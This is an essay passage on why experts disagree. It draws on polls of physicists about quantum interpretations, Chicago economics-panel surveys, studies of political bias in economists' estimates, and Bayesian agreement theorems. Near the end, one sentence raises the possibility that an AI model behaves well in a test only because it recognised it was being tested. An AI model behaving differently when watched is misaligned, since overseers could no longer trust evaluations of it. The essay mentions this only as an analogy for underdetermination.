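Neither poll can show whether support for the Copenhagen interpretation was changing. Tegmark took his result as a sign that support was falling, but fourteen years later the interpretation's share at Traunkirchen was 15 points higher than in his poll. Even if both polls had been random samples of physicists, the margin of error on that difference would be about 21 points either way. Tegmark called his poll "highly informal and unscientific", since several people voted more than once and many abstained. At Traunkirchen,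 people could tick more than one answer.

A conference poll's results depend even more on who attends than on how many do. Nobody at Traunkirchen chose pilot-wave theory. Two years later, Travis Norsen and Sarah Nelson polled 76 people at "Quantum Theory Without Observers", a conference in Bielefeld, Germany. There, 63% chose pilot-wave theory and 4% chose Copenhagen. Norsen and Nelson attributed the result to an invitation process that favoured people with realist views.

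Jedlička and colleagues conclude that preferences have been fairly stable since 1997 and that most of the swings in the polls come from biased audiences. Their poll is weak evidence for this, because it had only 30 answers and named only three interpretations, so respondents who preferred any other had to tick "other". Broader samples are more helpful. The Copenhagen interpretation got 39% in 2016 and 36% in both of the large surveys of 2025, which suggests little movement, though only over nine years.

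Support for information-based views may have risen, from around 7% in 2016 to 17% in the *Nature* survey. But in a *Physics Magazine* poll that opened the same month *Nature* published its results, only 9% chose QBism, the only information-based option. The whole apparent rise could therefore be due to differences in how the options were worded.

### What experiments settled

Albert Einstein thought that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and that nothing done in one place can instantly affect a distant one. Physicists call the combination local realism. In the 1960s John Bell showed that experiments could test it, though for decades it had seemed a matter of taste.

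The version of Bell's argument that most experimenters use concerns pairs of entangled particles, whose quantum states remain linked when they are far apart. One particle goes to a laboratory that measures either property A or property A′, and the other to a laboratory that measures either B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. If local realism is true, each pair already carries an answer to all four possible measurements, and the choice made in one laboratory can't alter the answer in the other. Now consider the quantity

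S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So S is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products on any pair, so they choose the settings at random and estimate the four averages separately. Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

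Experiments from the 1970s onwards gave values above 2, but each left a loophole. In some, the detectors missed many particles, and those they caught might have been unrepresentative. In others, the two sides were close enough for a light-speed signal to carry information about one side's setting to the other. In 2015 a group in Delft closed both loopholes in a single experiment, using electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. From 245 trials it obtained S = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Under local realism, a result that extreme would have had about a 4% chance of occurring, so the evidence was suggestive but not overwhelming. Later that year, groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, reported photon tests that closed the same loopholes, with results that would have been far less likely under local realism.

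These tests ruled out local realism, the position Einstein had hoped was correct, unless the particles and the choice of settings were somehow correlated in advance, which few physicists believe. They did not rule out any of the five views described above. In pilot-wave theory and spontaneous collapse, distant particles do affect each other. Followers of Copenhagen and of information-based views mostly deny that the results existed before the measurements, and in many worlds a measurement has more than one result.

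Spontaneous collapse is easier to test. In most such models, the collapses give charged particles tiny random kicks, which should make matter emit faint X-rays. In 2021 a group using a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported too little radiation for the simplest version of a model in which gravity causes collapse. In 2025 the team behind XENONnT, a dark-matter detector under the same mountain, reported limits that exclude the values first proposed for continuous spontaneous localization, a successor to the 1986 model. Defenders can still choose other values or change how the random kicks behave, so the results rule out some versions of the idea but not all of them. If an experiment found the extra radiation and nothing else explained it, supporters of the other four views would have to accept that the standard equation is wrong.

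Physicists have also tried to test pilot-wave theory. Shortly before the *Nature* survey appeared, one group argued that the measured speed of quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers that should stop them, did not fit Bohm's version. This is harder to interpret because Bohm built his theory to reproduce the standard predictions. If it does, a real mismatch would count against standard quantum mechanics too, and it is more likely that somebody misapplied the theory.

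### The same people on tested and untested questions

Anton Zeilinger and Alain Aspect shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for experiments on entangled particles. At a 2025 meeting on Heligoland marking the centenary of quantum mechanics, Zeilinger said that "there is no quantum world", meaning that quantum states describe information. Aspect replied that he disagreed. They have no such dispute about whether experiments violate Bell's inequality.

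The polls show the same pattern on a larger scale. At Traunkirchen, Schlosshauer and colleagues took the violation as given and asked what it means. Of those polled, 64% said that local realism is untenable, and 52% said that measurements nobody performs have no results. In the *Nature* survey, 39% thought that measuring one entangled particle has a real and instantaneous influence on the other. The rest disagreed in various ways or were unsure. Some who said yes may only have meant that the experimenter's information changes instantly.

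Physicists agree that Bell's inequality is violated but disagree about what quantum mechanics means. A greater ability to reach agreement might explain why physicists agree more than philosophers do, but it cannot explain this difference, because the same people, with the same ability and training, are considering both questions. Their agreement was also not limited to what seemed natural to them, since they accepted the violations even though local realism had seemed obvious to Einstein. The most plausible explanation is that local realism and quantum mechanics predict different values of S, while most of the rival interpretations predict the same results for everything, a situation that philosophers of science call underdetermination.

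The two questions also differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison. One is about the value of S, which is a number, while the other depends on the vague words "real" and "measurement". A mistake about S will make a physicist's equipment fail, but a physicist can be wrong about many worlds and carry on working as before.

Being able to test rival answers in principle isn't enough to bring agreement. Afshordi and colleagues also asked about questions on which the rival answers make different predictions but nobody has yet carried out a decisive test, and their respondents were divided there too. On the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, 19% chose string theory, 18% said gravity is not quantum, 13% chose loop quantum gravity and 29% had no opinion.

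New data may have changed physicists' views on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. At the 2024 Copenhagen conference, 38% thought its density was constant and 16% thought it varied over time. In the *Physics Magazine* poll a year later, the figures were 24% and 26%. Between the two polls, the DESI project, which maps the positions of galaxies, released results that some physicists read as a sign that the density varies. Afshordi and colleagues mention these results as a possible cause of the shift, but the two polls reached different people, and the Bielefeld poll shows how much that can affect the answers.

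Where tests are missing, other factors influence which interpretation physicists choose. At Traunkirchen, 58% said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in this choice. Renato Renner, a physicist at ETH Zurich, calls it deeply emotional, since supporters of each view must give something up, such as a single world or a reality that is the same for all observers. Views on separate questions are also correlated. In the *Physics Magazine* poll, 87 people chose both many worlds and the idea that a multiverse explains why the constants of nature permit life, compared with about 36 expected if the two answers were unrelated.

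### Physicists who do not study the question

Most physicists can do their work without choosing an interpretation. One could therefore object that the polls mainly record the casual opinions of people who learned the Copenhagen interpretation as students and haven't thought about it since. If so, the polls provide little evidence about experts who know each other's arguments.

There is much evidence for the first part of this. Sivasundaram and Nielsen found that only a minority of their respondents were familiar with the basic concepts of the debate, and 36% had no preferred interpretation. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) also concludes from that poll that commitment is often weaker outside specialist circles. Robert Spekkens, who works on quantum foundations at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, thinks many advocates of Copenhagen accept it without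 examining it. In the *Nature* survey, 86% said that attempts to interpret the mathematics are valuable, but people who disagree had little reason to reply, and CERN Courier suspects that the survey undersampled them.

But removing the casual answers would probably make the field look more divided. Among respondents to the *Nature* survey who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations, only 20% chose Copenhagen, compared with 33% of theorists in general and nearly half of experimentalists. The physicists who know the arguments best are therefore the least likely to choose the most popular answer, though they might in principle have agreed on another.

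The conference polls make that unlikely. They can't measure trends, but the people at Traunkirchen and Bielefeld had mostly come because they cared about the foundations of quantum mechanics. Even so, pilot-wave theory got no votes at Traunkirchen and 63% at Bielefeld. Familiarity with the arguments had not settled everyone's views at Traunkirchen either. About a third said they had never changed their interpretation, but according to MIT Technology Review, 21% had changed it several times, including one respondent who sometimes did so several times a day.

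## Economists in expert panels

Economists have far more data than philosophers, but unlike physicists they can seldom settle a question with a decisive experiment. They cannot, for example, rerun a recession under a different policy. They also have a reputation for quarrelling, which news programmes encourage by inviting one economist from each side. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has polled a panel of leading economists since September 2011. The school's Clark Center now runs the panel, but many people still call it the IGM panel, after the school's Initiative on Global Markets.

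The organisers pick the members. According to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*, all are senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe. The original US panel drew equally on seven top departments and included men and women of different ages and political persuasions. It has since grown, and the Clark Center listed 45 US members in a May 2026 poll.

Members receive a statement about policy or the economy and answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. They can also decline to give an opinion. The organisers usually circulate a draft first so that members can object to vague wording. Since 2022, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the organisers have used "substantial" to describe an effect large enough to matter for the behaviour in question.

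Each member also rates their confidence from 1 to 10, and the Clark Center publishes a version of the results weighted by confidence. If three members agree with confidence 9 and three disagree with confidence 3, the unweighted split is 50/50 and the weighted split is 75/25. Weighting lowers pairwise disagreement from 0.5 to about 0.38 in this example, so it can make a panel look more united than a head count would.

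### Agreement on the panel's early statements

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed how the panel's 41 members had answered 80 statements by October 2012. They merged the strong and weak versions of each answer and counted "no opinion" as uncertain. Only 6% of answers were on the opposite side from the consensus, and on 32 of the 80 statements none were.

This measure is generous because uncertainty doesn't count against consensus. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies of 2011 would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012. Although 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed, Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. On their stricter measure, 30% of answers overall differed from the most common answer to the statement being judged.

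Across all the statements, about 70% of answers matched the consensus, 24% were uncertain and 6% went against it. Pairwise disagreement calculated from these averages is 0.45, but most of it comes from pairs in which one economist has a view and the other is uncertain. Only about one pair in twelve takes opposite sides. Among the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about one pair in three takes opposite sides on whether the mind is physical.

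Gordon and Dahl also graded each statement by how much research economists had published on it. Statements with a large literature drew about 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and about 8 points fewer answers against the consensus than statements with no research. Members were also much more confident when the literature was large. They were most divided over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly stimulate US exports of goods, splitting almost equally between agreeing, disagreeing and being uncertain, which puts pairwise disagreement close to its maximum of 0.67. There was little research on the question at the time, and it had no obvious connection to party politics.

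This fits the idea that economists converge as evidence accumulates, but doesn't prove it. Gordon and Dahl graded the literature by their own judgement, and a question that economists have settled may look better researched than one they still argue about. They also compared different questions at one time, rather than following the same questions over many years.

They found no sign of the camps that economists traditionally describe, with conservatives at universities such as Chicago and Rochester and left-leaning economists at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley. Across all 820 possible pairs of members, pairs from the same department or with doctorates from the same university were no more alike in their answers than other pairs. Members who shared a specialism agreed more. Those who had worked in Washington for the same party seemed to agree somewhat more, but those who had worked for opposite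 parties were no more likely to disagree than other pairs.

Gordon and Dahl then looked at the statements on which free-market economists would be expected to disagree with those who worry about inequality or market failure. The number of free-market answers varied between members about as much as it would if every member were equally likely to give one. If the panel had contained two camps, some members would have given the free-market answer repeatedly and others almost never.

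The third premise of the argument from expert disagreement is that elite experts stay divided for decades on many central questions of their fields. The panel's results show that able people who share a large body of evidence often agree, even in a field known for its quarrels, so a proponent of the argument can't assume that experts normally stay divided. But the results don't refute the premise, because the panel mostly answers questions about current policy, and economists could agree on these while disagreeing about deeper theory.

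### Selection and hidden alignment

One possible objection is that the organisers chose both the people and the questions. The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* argues that Gordon and Dahl present agreement among 41 selected economists as agreement among economists in general, and that the panel's questions are often very uncontroversial. The second point is more serious, because adding a dozen statements that no economist would dispute lowers the average level of disagreement without bringing anyone's views closer together.

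Another objection is that dissent may follow political lines even when agreement is high. Suppose 90% of economists give the same answer to each of ten questions. The dissenters might be different people each time, or they might be the same people, all on the political right. Average agreement is the same in both cases, but the answers line up with politics only in the second, a pattern sociologists call alignment.

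In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) reanalysed the panel's answers and concluded that alignment describes economists better than consensus or polarisation. Members who were further apart ideologically also tended to differ in party, department and social circle. Gordon and Dahl had found no department effect in the same data, perhaps partly because they looked for separate clusters, which people spread evenly from left to right don't form.

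In *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, Van Gunten (2023) found the same combination of fairly high agreement and ideological alignment in representative 2000 and 2011 surveys of American economists. This matters because nobody had hand-picked the respondents. He found no second dimension that separated Keynesians, who favour using government spending to steady the economy, from their opponents.

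Economists' disagreements therefore look more like a political tilt than a split into two schools. Someone who knows one of an economist's minority opinions may be able to guess others, which is harder with a philosopher.

Surveys of American economists also show some change in agreement over time. Kearl and colleagues published one in 1979, *A Confusion of Economists?*, and Alston, Kearl and Vaughan published another in 1992. In 2021, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Pérez reported that consensus had grown in recent decades, particularly on the economy as a whole and on fiscal policy, which includes one of the profession's oldest disputes, over government spending in a slump.

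The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic gave economists two large episodes of such spending to study, which may have helped. But the profession's membership changed between surveys, so the results can't show whether economists changed their minds or younger ones with different views replaced them. Still, the trend is more encouraging than the one among philosophers, whose views on their most divisive questions hardly changed between 2009 and 2020.

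### What the panels expect from AI

If economists agree less when research is scarce, they should have trouble agreeing on the effects of AI. The US and European panels considered AI and growth late in 2025, and the US panel considered AI and jobs in May 2026. The table gives the confidence-weighted results from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* and *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), counting "strongly agree" as "agree" and "strongly disagree" as "disagree". All the statements concern the next ten years. Pairwise disagreement here is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, with more confident members more likely to be drawn because of the weighting.

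| Statement | Agree (%) | Uncertain (%) | Disagree (%) | Disagreement, all answers | Disagreement, those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will substantially raise the growth of income per person (US panel) | 46 | 47 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| The same statement (European panel) | 44 | 50 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| AI will hurt the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers (US panel) | 51 | 36 | 13 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
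| AI will substantially raise unemployment rates (US panel) | 9 | 66 | 25 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The US panel agreed most on whether AI will make the returns to education substantially more uncertain, and 69% thought it would. Pairwise disagreement was between 0.43 and 0.48, depending on how the other 31% split between being uncertain and disagreeing.

Although the figure for high-skilled workers is 0.59, only about 13% of pairs take opposite sides, and most of the rest of the disagreement comes from uncertainty. Unemployment has the highest figure in the table for those who took a side but the lowest for all answers, because two-thirds of the weighted answers were "uncertain" and two uncertain economists count as agreeing. In a sense they do agree, since both think the evidence doesn't settle the question. Gordon and Dahl likewise wrote that economists with the same evidence could agree that it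 was ambiguous.

Economists on the panel were much more willing to say they didn't know than philosophers are when asked about the nature of mind, perhaps because an unemployment forecast can turn out to be wrong within ten years.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the wording of the statements. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth commented that technologies that displace labour have historically led people to leave the workforce rather than raised unemployment. An economist who expects many people to lose their jobs and stop looking for work could therefore reject the statement about unemployment, while a colleague who expects the same job losses accepts it. Olivier Blanchard agreed with the statement about growth, but said he meant a better-than-even chance of adding at least 0.5% to productivity growth, which might not all reach output. A more cautious economist with the same forecast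 could have answered "uncertain".

Others disagreed about facts. Daron Acemoglu of MIT doubted that AI would substantially raise growth because the applications that would make workers much more productive don't exist yet, and because complex organisations take time to adopt new tools. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected substantial gains and thought the early statistics might understate them. Both pointed to their own research. They could follow each other's arguments, but each had to judge how closely the future would resemble the past.

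Groups with quite different backgrounds can arrive at similar median forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with the roughly 2% that official and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run. However, these medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed.

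### Estimates and values

When the Chicago panel considered the US stimulus package of 2009, 92% agreed that it had reduced unemployment, but only a little over half thought its benefits had exceeded its costs, and a third were uncertain. Whether the stimulus created jobs is a question about cause and effect, but whether it was worth the money also depends on its effects on later taxes and debt, which are harder to estimate, and on how much a job for someone today matters compared with a tax bill for someone else later.

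In a survey published in 1998, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tried to separate the roles of factual beliefs and values in economists' policy views. They questioned labour and public-finance economists at forty leading universities, and about half replied. They asked respondents which policies they favoured, how large they thought the economic quantities behind those policies were, and what their values were. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024) reports that Fuchs and his colleagues considered the strong correlation between economists' positions and their values one of their most important findings.

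A standard formula for the tax rate on the highest incomes shows how estimates and values can both matter:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here e is an estimate of how strongly top earners respond to tax. If e is 0.2, they report 0.2% less income when the share they keep of each extra dollar falls by 1%. The number a describes how incomes are distributed at the top, and economists often use 1.5 for the United States. The last term, g, is a value judgement about how much an extra dollar for a top earner is worth compared with a dollar of public revenue. Someone who cares only about raising revenue from the rich would set g to zero.

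An economist who sets g at zero and e at 0.2 gets a best top rate of 1 / 1.3, or 77%. A second economist also sets g at zero but thinks that top earners respond more strongly, with e at 0.44, and gets 60%. A third accepts the lower estimate of 0.2 but thinks a dollar for a top earner is worth half as much as a dollar of revenue, so she sets g at 0.5 and gets 0.5 / 0.8, or about 63%. In a poll limited to the best tax rate, the second and third economists would give nearly the same answer, although the second differs from the first about a fact and the third differs from the first about a value.

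More research can bring economists closer on e without bringing them closer on g. The stimulus answers suggest that economists can agree on at least some facts while disagreeing about the policy.

### Whether politics affects the estimates

This separation works only if economists don't let their values influence their estimates. Jelveh and colleagues tested this by looking for signs of political leaning in economists' academic writing. They matched members of the American Economic Association to records of campaign donations and to 35 petitions. Of the 238 economists who had donated and whose petition signatures showed a recognisable leaning, 237 leaned the same way in their donations, and the other had no clear leaning in donations.

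Jelveh and colleagues then trained a program to predict these leanings from the phrases in economists' articles, adjusting for topic so that it wouldn't just learn that labour economists lean left. The program predicted well for economists outside the training data. The researchers used its predictions to score every economist, including those who had never donated or signed anything, and compared the scores with published estimates of things like the effect of the minimum wage. Economists with left-leaning scores tended to report estimates that favoured government intervention, and those with right-leaning scores the opposite.

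The difference in estimates of how top earners respond to tax is large enough to matter. Jelveh and colleagues calculate that moving from the most left-wing author's estimate to the most right-wing author's lowers the best top tax rate from 77% to 60%. These are the two rates in the example above, which result from estimates of about 0.2 and 0.44. Two typical economists would differ by less, because these estimates come from the two ends of the political range.

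The scores also correlated with Chicago panel members' answers to the statements that Gordon and Dahl had classified as politically divisive. This supports the view of Van Gunten and his colleagues that the panel has an ideological divide.

Jelveh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation. Politics might influence which methods economists choose or which results they trust, but an economist who finds that taxes do little harm might move to the left as a result. Authors on the left and right may also have studied different countries or periods. Studies in which many teams analyse the same dataset rule out that last explanation.

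In *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that in his experience most economists chose their party long before they studied economics, which makes it less likely that their findings explain their politics. He also complains that the panel's answers on the stimulus were about what one would expect from a group of laypeople with two Democrats for every Republican. But when he analyzed a survey comparing economists with the American public, he found that a strong consensus among economists remained after he controlled for party and ideology. Economists of the left and right agreed on many points that most people reject.

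In a similar defence of the profession, the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that economists across the political spectrum have reached consensus on a number of issues, and that peer review can limit the influence of ideology. Jelveh and colleagues found no correlation between the politics of journal editors and that of the articles in their journals, which is evidence against the suspicion that editors favour articles that match their own politics. This finding doesn't rule out that economists' politics influence their estimates before they submit their articles.

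### The same statement under different names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested for bias with an experiment, which makes cause and effect easier to establish. Between October 2017 and April 2018, they asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate the same 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each statement, some participants saw a mainstream name, others saw a less mainstream one, and a separate group saw no names. For example, a statement might appear under the name of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud.

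The average rating was about 3.6 with a mainstream name attached, 0.26 points lower with a less mainstream name, and 0.41 points lower with no name. A fall of 0.26 is equivalent to about one economist in four moving one step down the scale. Yet when Javdani and Chang asked how people should judge an argument, 82% of participants said that one should reject a claim only because of its content.

Attributing a statement to a less mainstream author lowered agreement by about 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36% among those on the far right. Most of the less mainstream authors were to the left of the mainstream ones, so political bias would produce this pattern. A defender of economists could reply that a respected specialist's endorsement is evidence that a hard-to-judge statement is true. Javdani and Chang answer that if the mainstream authors were objectively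 more credible, changing the name should affect all economists about equally, whatever their politics.

Their answer shows that politics affects whom economists trust, but not that this trust is irrational. An economist who has concluded, after honest study, that Marxist economists are usually wrong has a reason to doubt the next claim from one. A left-wing colleague who read the same history differently would have less reason. Each would judge new claims by past conclusions, so their disagreement could persist without either making an obvious mistake in reasoning.

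Another possible reply is that participants had nothing at stake, so they skimmed the statements and relied on famous names. But Javdani and Chang report that people who saw mainstream names took as long over the survey as those who saw less mainstream ones, and that the results hardly changed when they analyzed faster and slower participants separately. They also chose dense statements with several possible readings, because bias is easier to detect in such statements. The effect might well be smaller for the clearer statements that the Chicago panel receives.

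Removing the name lowered agreement by similar amounts across the political range, which suggests that deference to authority mattered more than politics. More training doesn't appear to remove either bias. Javdani and Chang later ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries. According to IZA, the labour-economics institute that published the study, PhD students were the most biased group, even though they claimed to judge independently.

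## What it means for experts to share the same evidence

If two economists have read the same fifty studies of the minimum wage, they share the evidence in one sense. Whether the studies should lead them to the same view depends on what else they have in common. Mathematicians and economists have worked out exactly some of the conditions under which two ideal reasoners would have to agree.

The ideal reasoner in this work is a Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. When a Bayesian learns a result D that bears on a hypothesis H, the rule is

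odds on H afterwards = odds on H before × (probability of D if H is true ÷ probability of D if H is false)

Statisticians call a person's belief before learning a result the prior and the belief afterward the posterior. If a result is four times as likely when a hypothesis H is true as when H is false, learning the result multiplies the odds on H by four.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who watch the same stream of data will eventually make the same predictions about the rest of it, even if their priors were very different. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, the condition is that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible.

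Suppose one gambler is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. If 60% of a million tosses come up heads, the first gambler will attribute this to extraordinary luck and still expect heads half the time. If he had allowed one chance in a thousand that his rival was right, about a thousand tosses would have changed his mind.

Most experts probably meet this condition, since few are absolutely certain of their theories. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". But Blackwell and Dubins proved only that people will agree about future data. Experts usually want to know what explains the data, and they can disagree about that while making identical predictions. Experts who disagree for decades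 therefore need not be irrational, dogmatic or short of data.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

People can also learn from each other's opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have quite different information. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

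In Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, 1/3 could come from one toss or four, so they may not agree at once, but they will eventually if they keep revising and announcing their figures.

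Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract case that also works with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. One card is picked at random and placed face down, and Ruth and Sam want to know whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ruth learns whether it is in the lower or the upper pair, Sam learns whether it is a 4, and each knows what kind of information the other gets. The card is a 1. Ruth knows it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is 1/2. Sam knows only that it isn't a 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, and neither has a reason to change their own.

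Now suppose Sam announces his 1/3 and Ruth replies that she is still at 1/2. If she had held the upper pair, she would have inferred from his 1/3 that the card was a 3, and she would have dropped to zero. Sam can therefore rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

Real experts often don't know their colleagues' opinions, let alone have common knowledge of them. Philosophers, for example, were poor at guessing their own profession's views. But such ignorance can't explain disputes between people who have argued in public for years. Zeilinger and Aspect, for instance, know each other's views of quantum mechanics and still disagree.

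Aumann considered two other explanations for disagreement. People who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, such as a tendency to ignore unpleasant information, or they may have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree, but he did not think this conclusive because suspected bias could also explain their disagreement.

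When two experts know each other's views and still disagree after decades, missing data is unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, they had different priors, or at least one of them reasons badly or believes the other does.

### Five results and three conclusions

Experts can have different priors even when they assign the same probability to the hypothesis itself. Suppose two economists, Anna and Ben, both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a retraining scheme raises people's earnings. They then read five studies, each finding that participants later earned more than non-participants.

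Anna thinks a study has an 80% chance of finding this if the scheme works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Ben distrusts the method because nobody assigned people to the scheme at random. He suspects that job centres send the people who are hardest to place in work to schemes that work, while those running useless schemes keep them going by picking applicants who would have done well anyway. He puts the chance of this finding at 40% if the scheme works and 60% if it doesn't.

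Each study multiplies Anna's odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After five studies, her odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Each study multiplies Ben's odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. After five studies, his odds are about 0.13 to 1, a probability of 12%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Five more studies with the same result would take Ben below 2% and Anna even closer to certainty.

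The studies provide some evidence about who is right about the method. Before reading them, Anna gave five such results in a row a 16% chance, and Ben gave them only about 4%. An impartial observer should therefore move towards Anna's view of the method, and so should Ben if he isn't certain of his own. But a third economist, Clara, shares Ben's suspicion more strongly, and she puts the chance of such a result in each study at 20% if the scheme works and 80% if it doesn't.

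| Economist | Chance of the result if the scheme works | Chance if it doesn't | Belief that it works after five results | Chance of the same result in a sixth study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Ben | 40% | 60% | 12% | 58% |
| Clara | 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 80% |

Anna thought the five results as likely beforehand as Clara did, and the two make the same forecast for the sixth study. They agree completely about future data, as Blackwell and Dubins would lead us to expect, but they hold opposite views of the scheme. They could not find out who is right from any number of studies of this kind, and would need a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in which a lottery decides who joins.

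The same long run of data can come from more than one state of the world, which Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) call an identification problem in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. They prove that disagreement between two people can remain large even when this problem is very small, so that both are almost sure what the data mean.

In one of their examples, two people watch an endless series of signals that point to either A or B. One is nearly certain that about 70% of the signals point the right way, and the other is nearly certain of a slightly different figure, say 71%. Both allow a tiny chance that the signals are meaningless. If 70% of the signals point to A, the person who expected 70% concludes that A is true. The person who expected 71% eventually decides that the signals are meaningless and returns to the probability he first gave A. If the two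 started with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds for A, they will end up at least one-third apart whatever the signals show. Beforehand, each was almost sure that he would learn the truth and the other would not.

Telling 70% from 71% would take around ten thousand signals, far more than most experts ever get on a disputed question. Acemoglu and his colleagues also show that people can hold similar beliefs for a long time before they drift apart, and that in some models the effect disappears if people treat very surprising frequencies as sufficiently unlikely. So the theorem probably doesn't explain many actual disputes, but it does undermine the argument that enough shared data must eventually produce agreement, because that argument assumes people are certain what the data would mean.

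Such doubts are often sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that radioactive residue at three sites in a country would suggest a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site tested would suggest faulty instruments.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

When two people read the same evidence and become more confident in opposite views, psychologists have often treated this as a sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that ideal Bayesians can do this too, even if they agree about how the evidence works.

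They give the example of two doctors deciding between two diseases. High cholesterol is likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. Suppose the chance is 80% in those cases and 20% in the others. Dr A thinks there is a 60% chance of disease 1 and a 90% chance that the patient's blood sugar is low. Dr B thinks there is a 40% chance of disease 1 and a 90% chance that blood sugar is high. When the test shows high cholesterol, Dr A's probability for disease 1 rises to 81% and Dr B's falls to 19%, which widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 62.

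Jern and his colleagues prove that this can't happen if the result depends only on the disease. Some other factor, like blood sugar, must also affect the result, and people must have different views about that factor. The doctors could measure the blood sugar, and their views would then move in the same direction. Economists who disagree about how people end up in a retraining scheme may find that much harder to check.

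In the best-known study of polarization, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups came away more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers find what they want to find. A supporter would then dismiss the study against deterrence as biased, but take the study in favour seriously because it went against what researchers supposedly wanted. The participants could therefore have been rational, but motivated reasoning would produce the same result.

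Dorst's *Rational Polarization* raises a problem for such explanations. A standard Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to have later, so she can't predict which way new evidence will move her. But people often can. For example, a student who chooses a free-market economics department over a left-leaning one can guess which way his opinions will shift. Dorst argues that such predictable shifts can still be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it rationally.

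### Underdetermination

Anna and Clara's dispute is a small example of underdetermination, which also prevents physicists from testing most interpretations of quantum mechanics against each other. A randomised trial would settle their dispute, but for some disputes no such test exists.

A more common form of the problem arises because scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, a point associated with the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories, so when it fails, scientists can choose which of these to reject. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was responsible, and found Neptune. When Mercury's motion also didn't fit the theory, some of them again proposed an unknown planet, but this time Newton's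 theory was wrong. Before Neptune was found, an able astronomer could reasonably have doubted either the theory or the assumption that all the planets were known.

Alignment researchers face a similar choice between explanations when a model behaves well in a test. It may have the aims its developers wanted, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Whether the evidence permits more than one opinion

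Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can hold different opinions and both be fully rational. Defenders of "uniqueness" say no, because a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim. Permissivists think evidence sometimes allows more than one.

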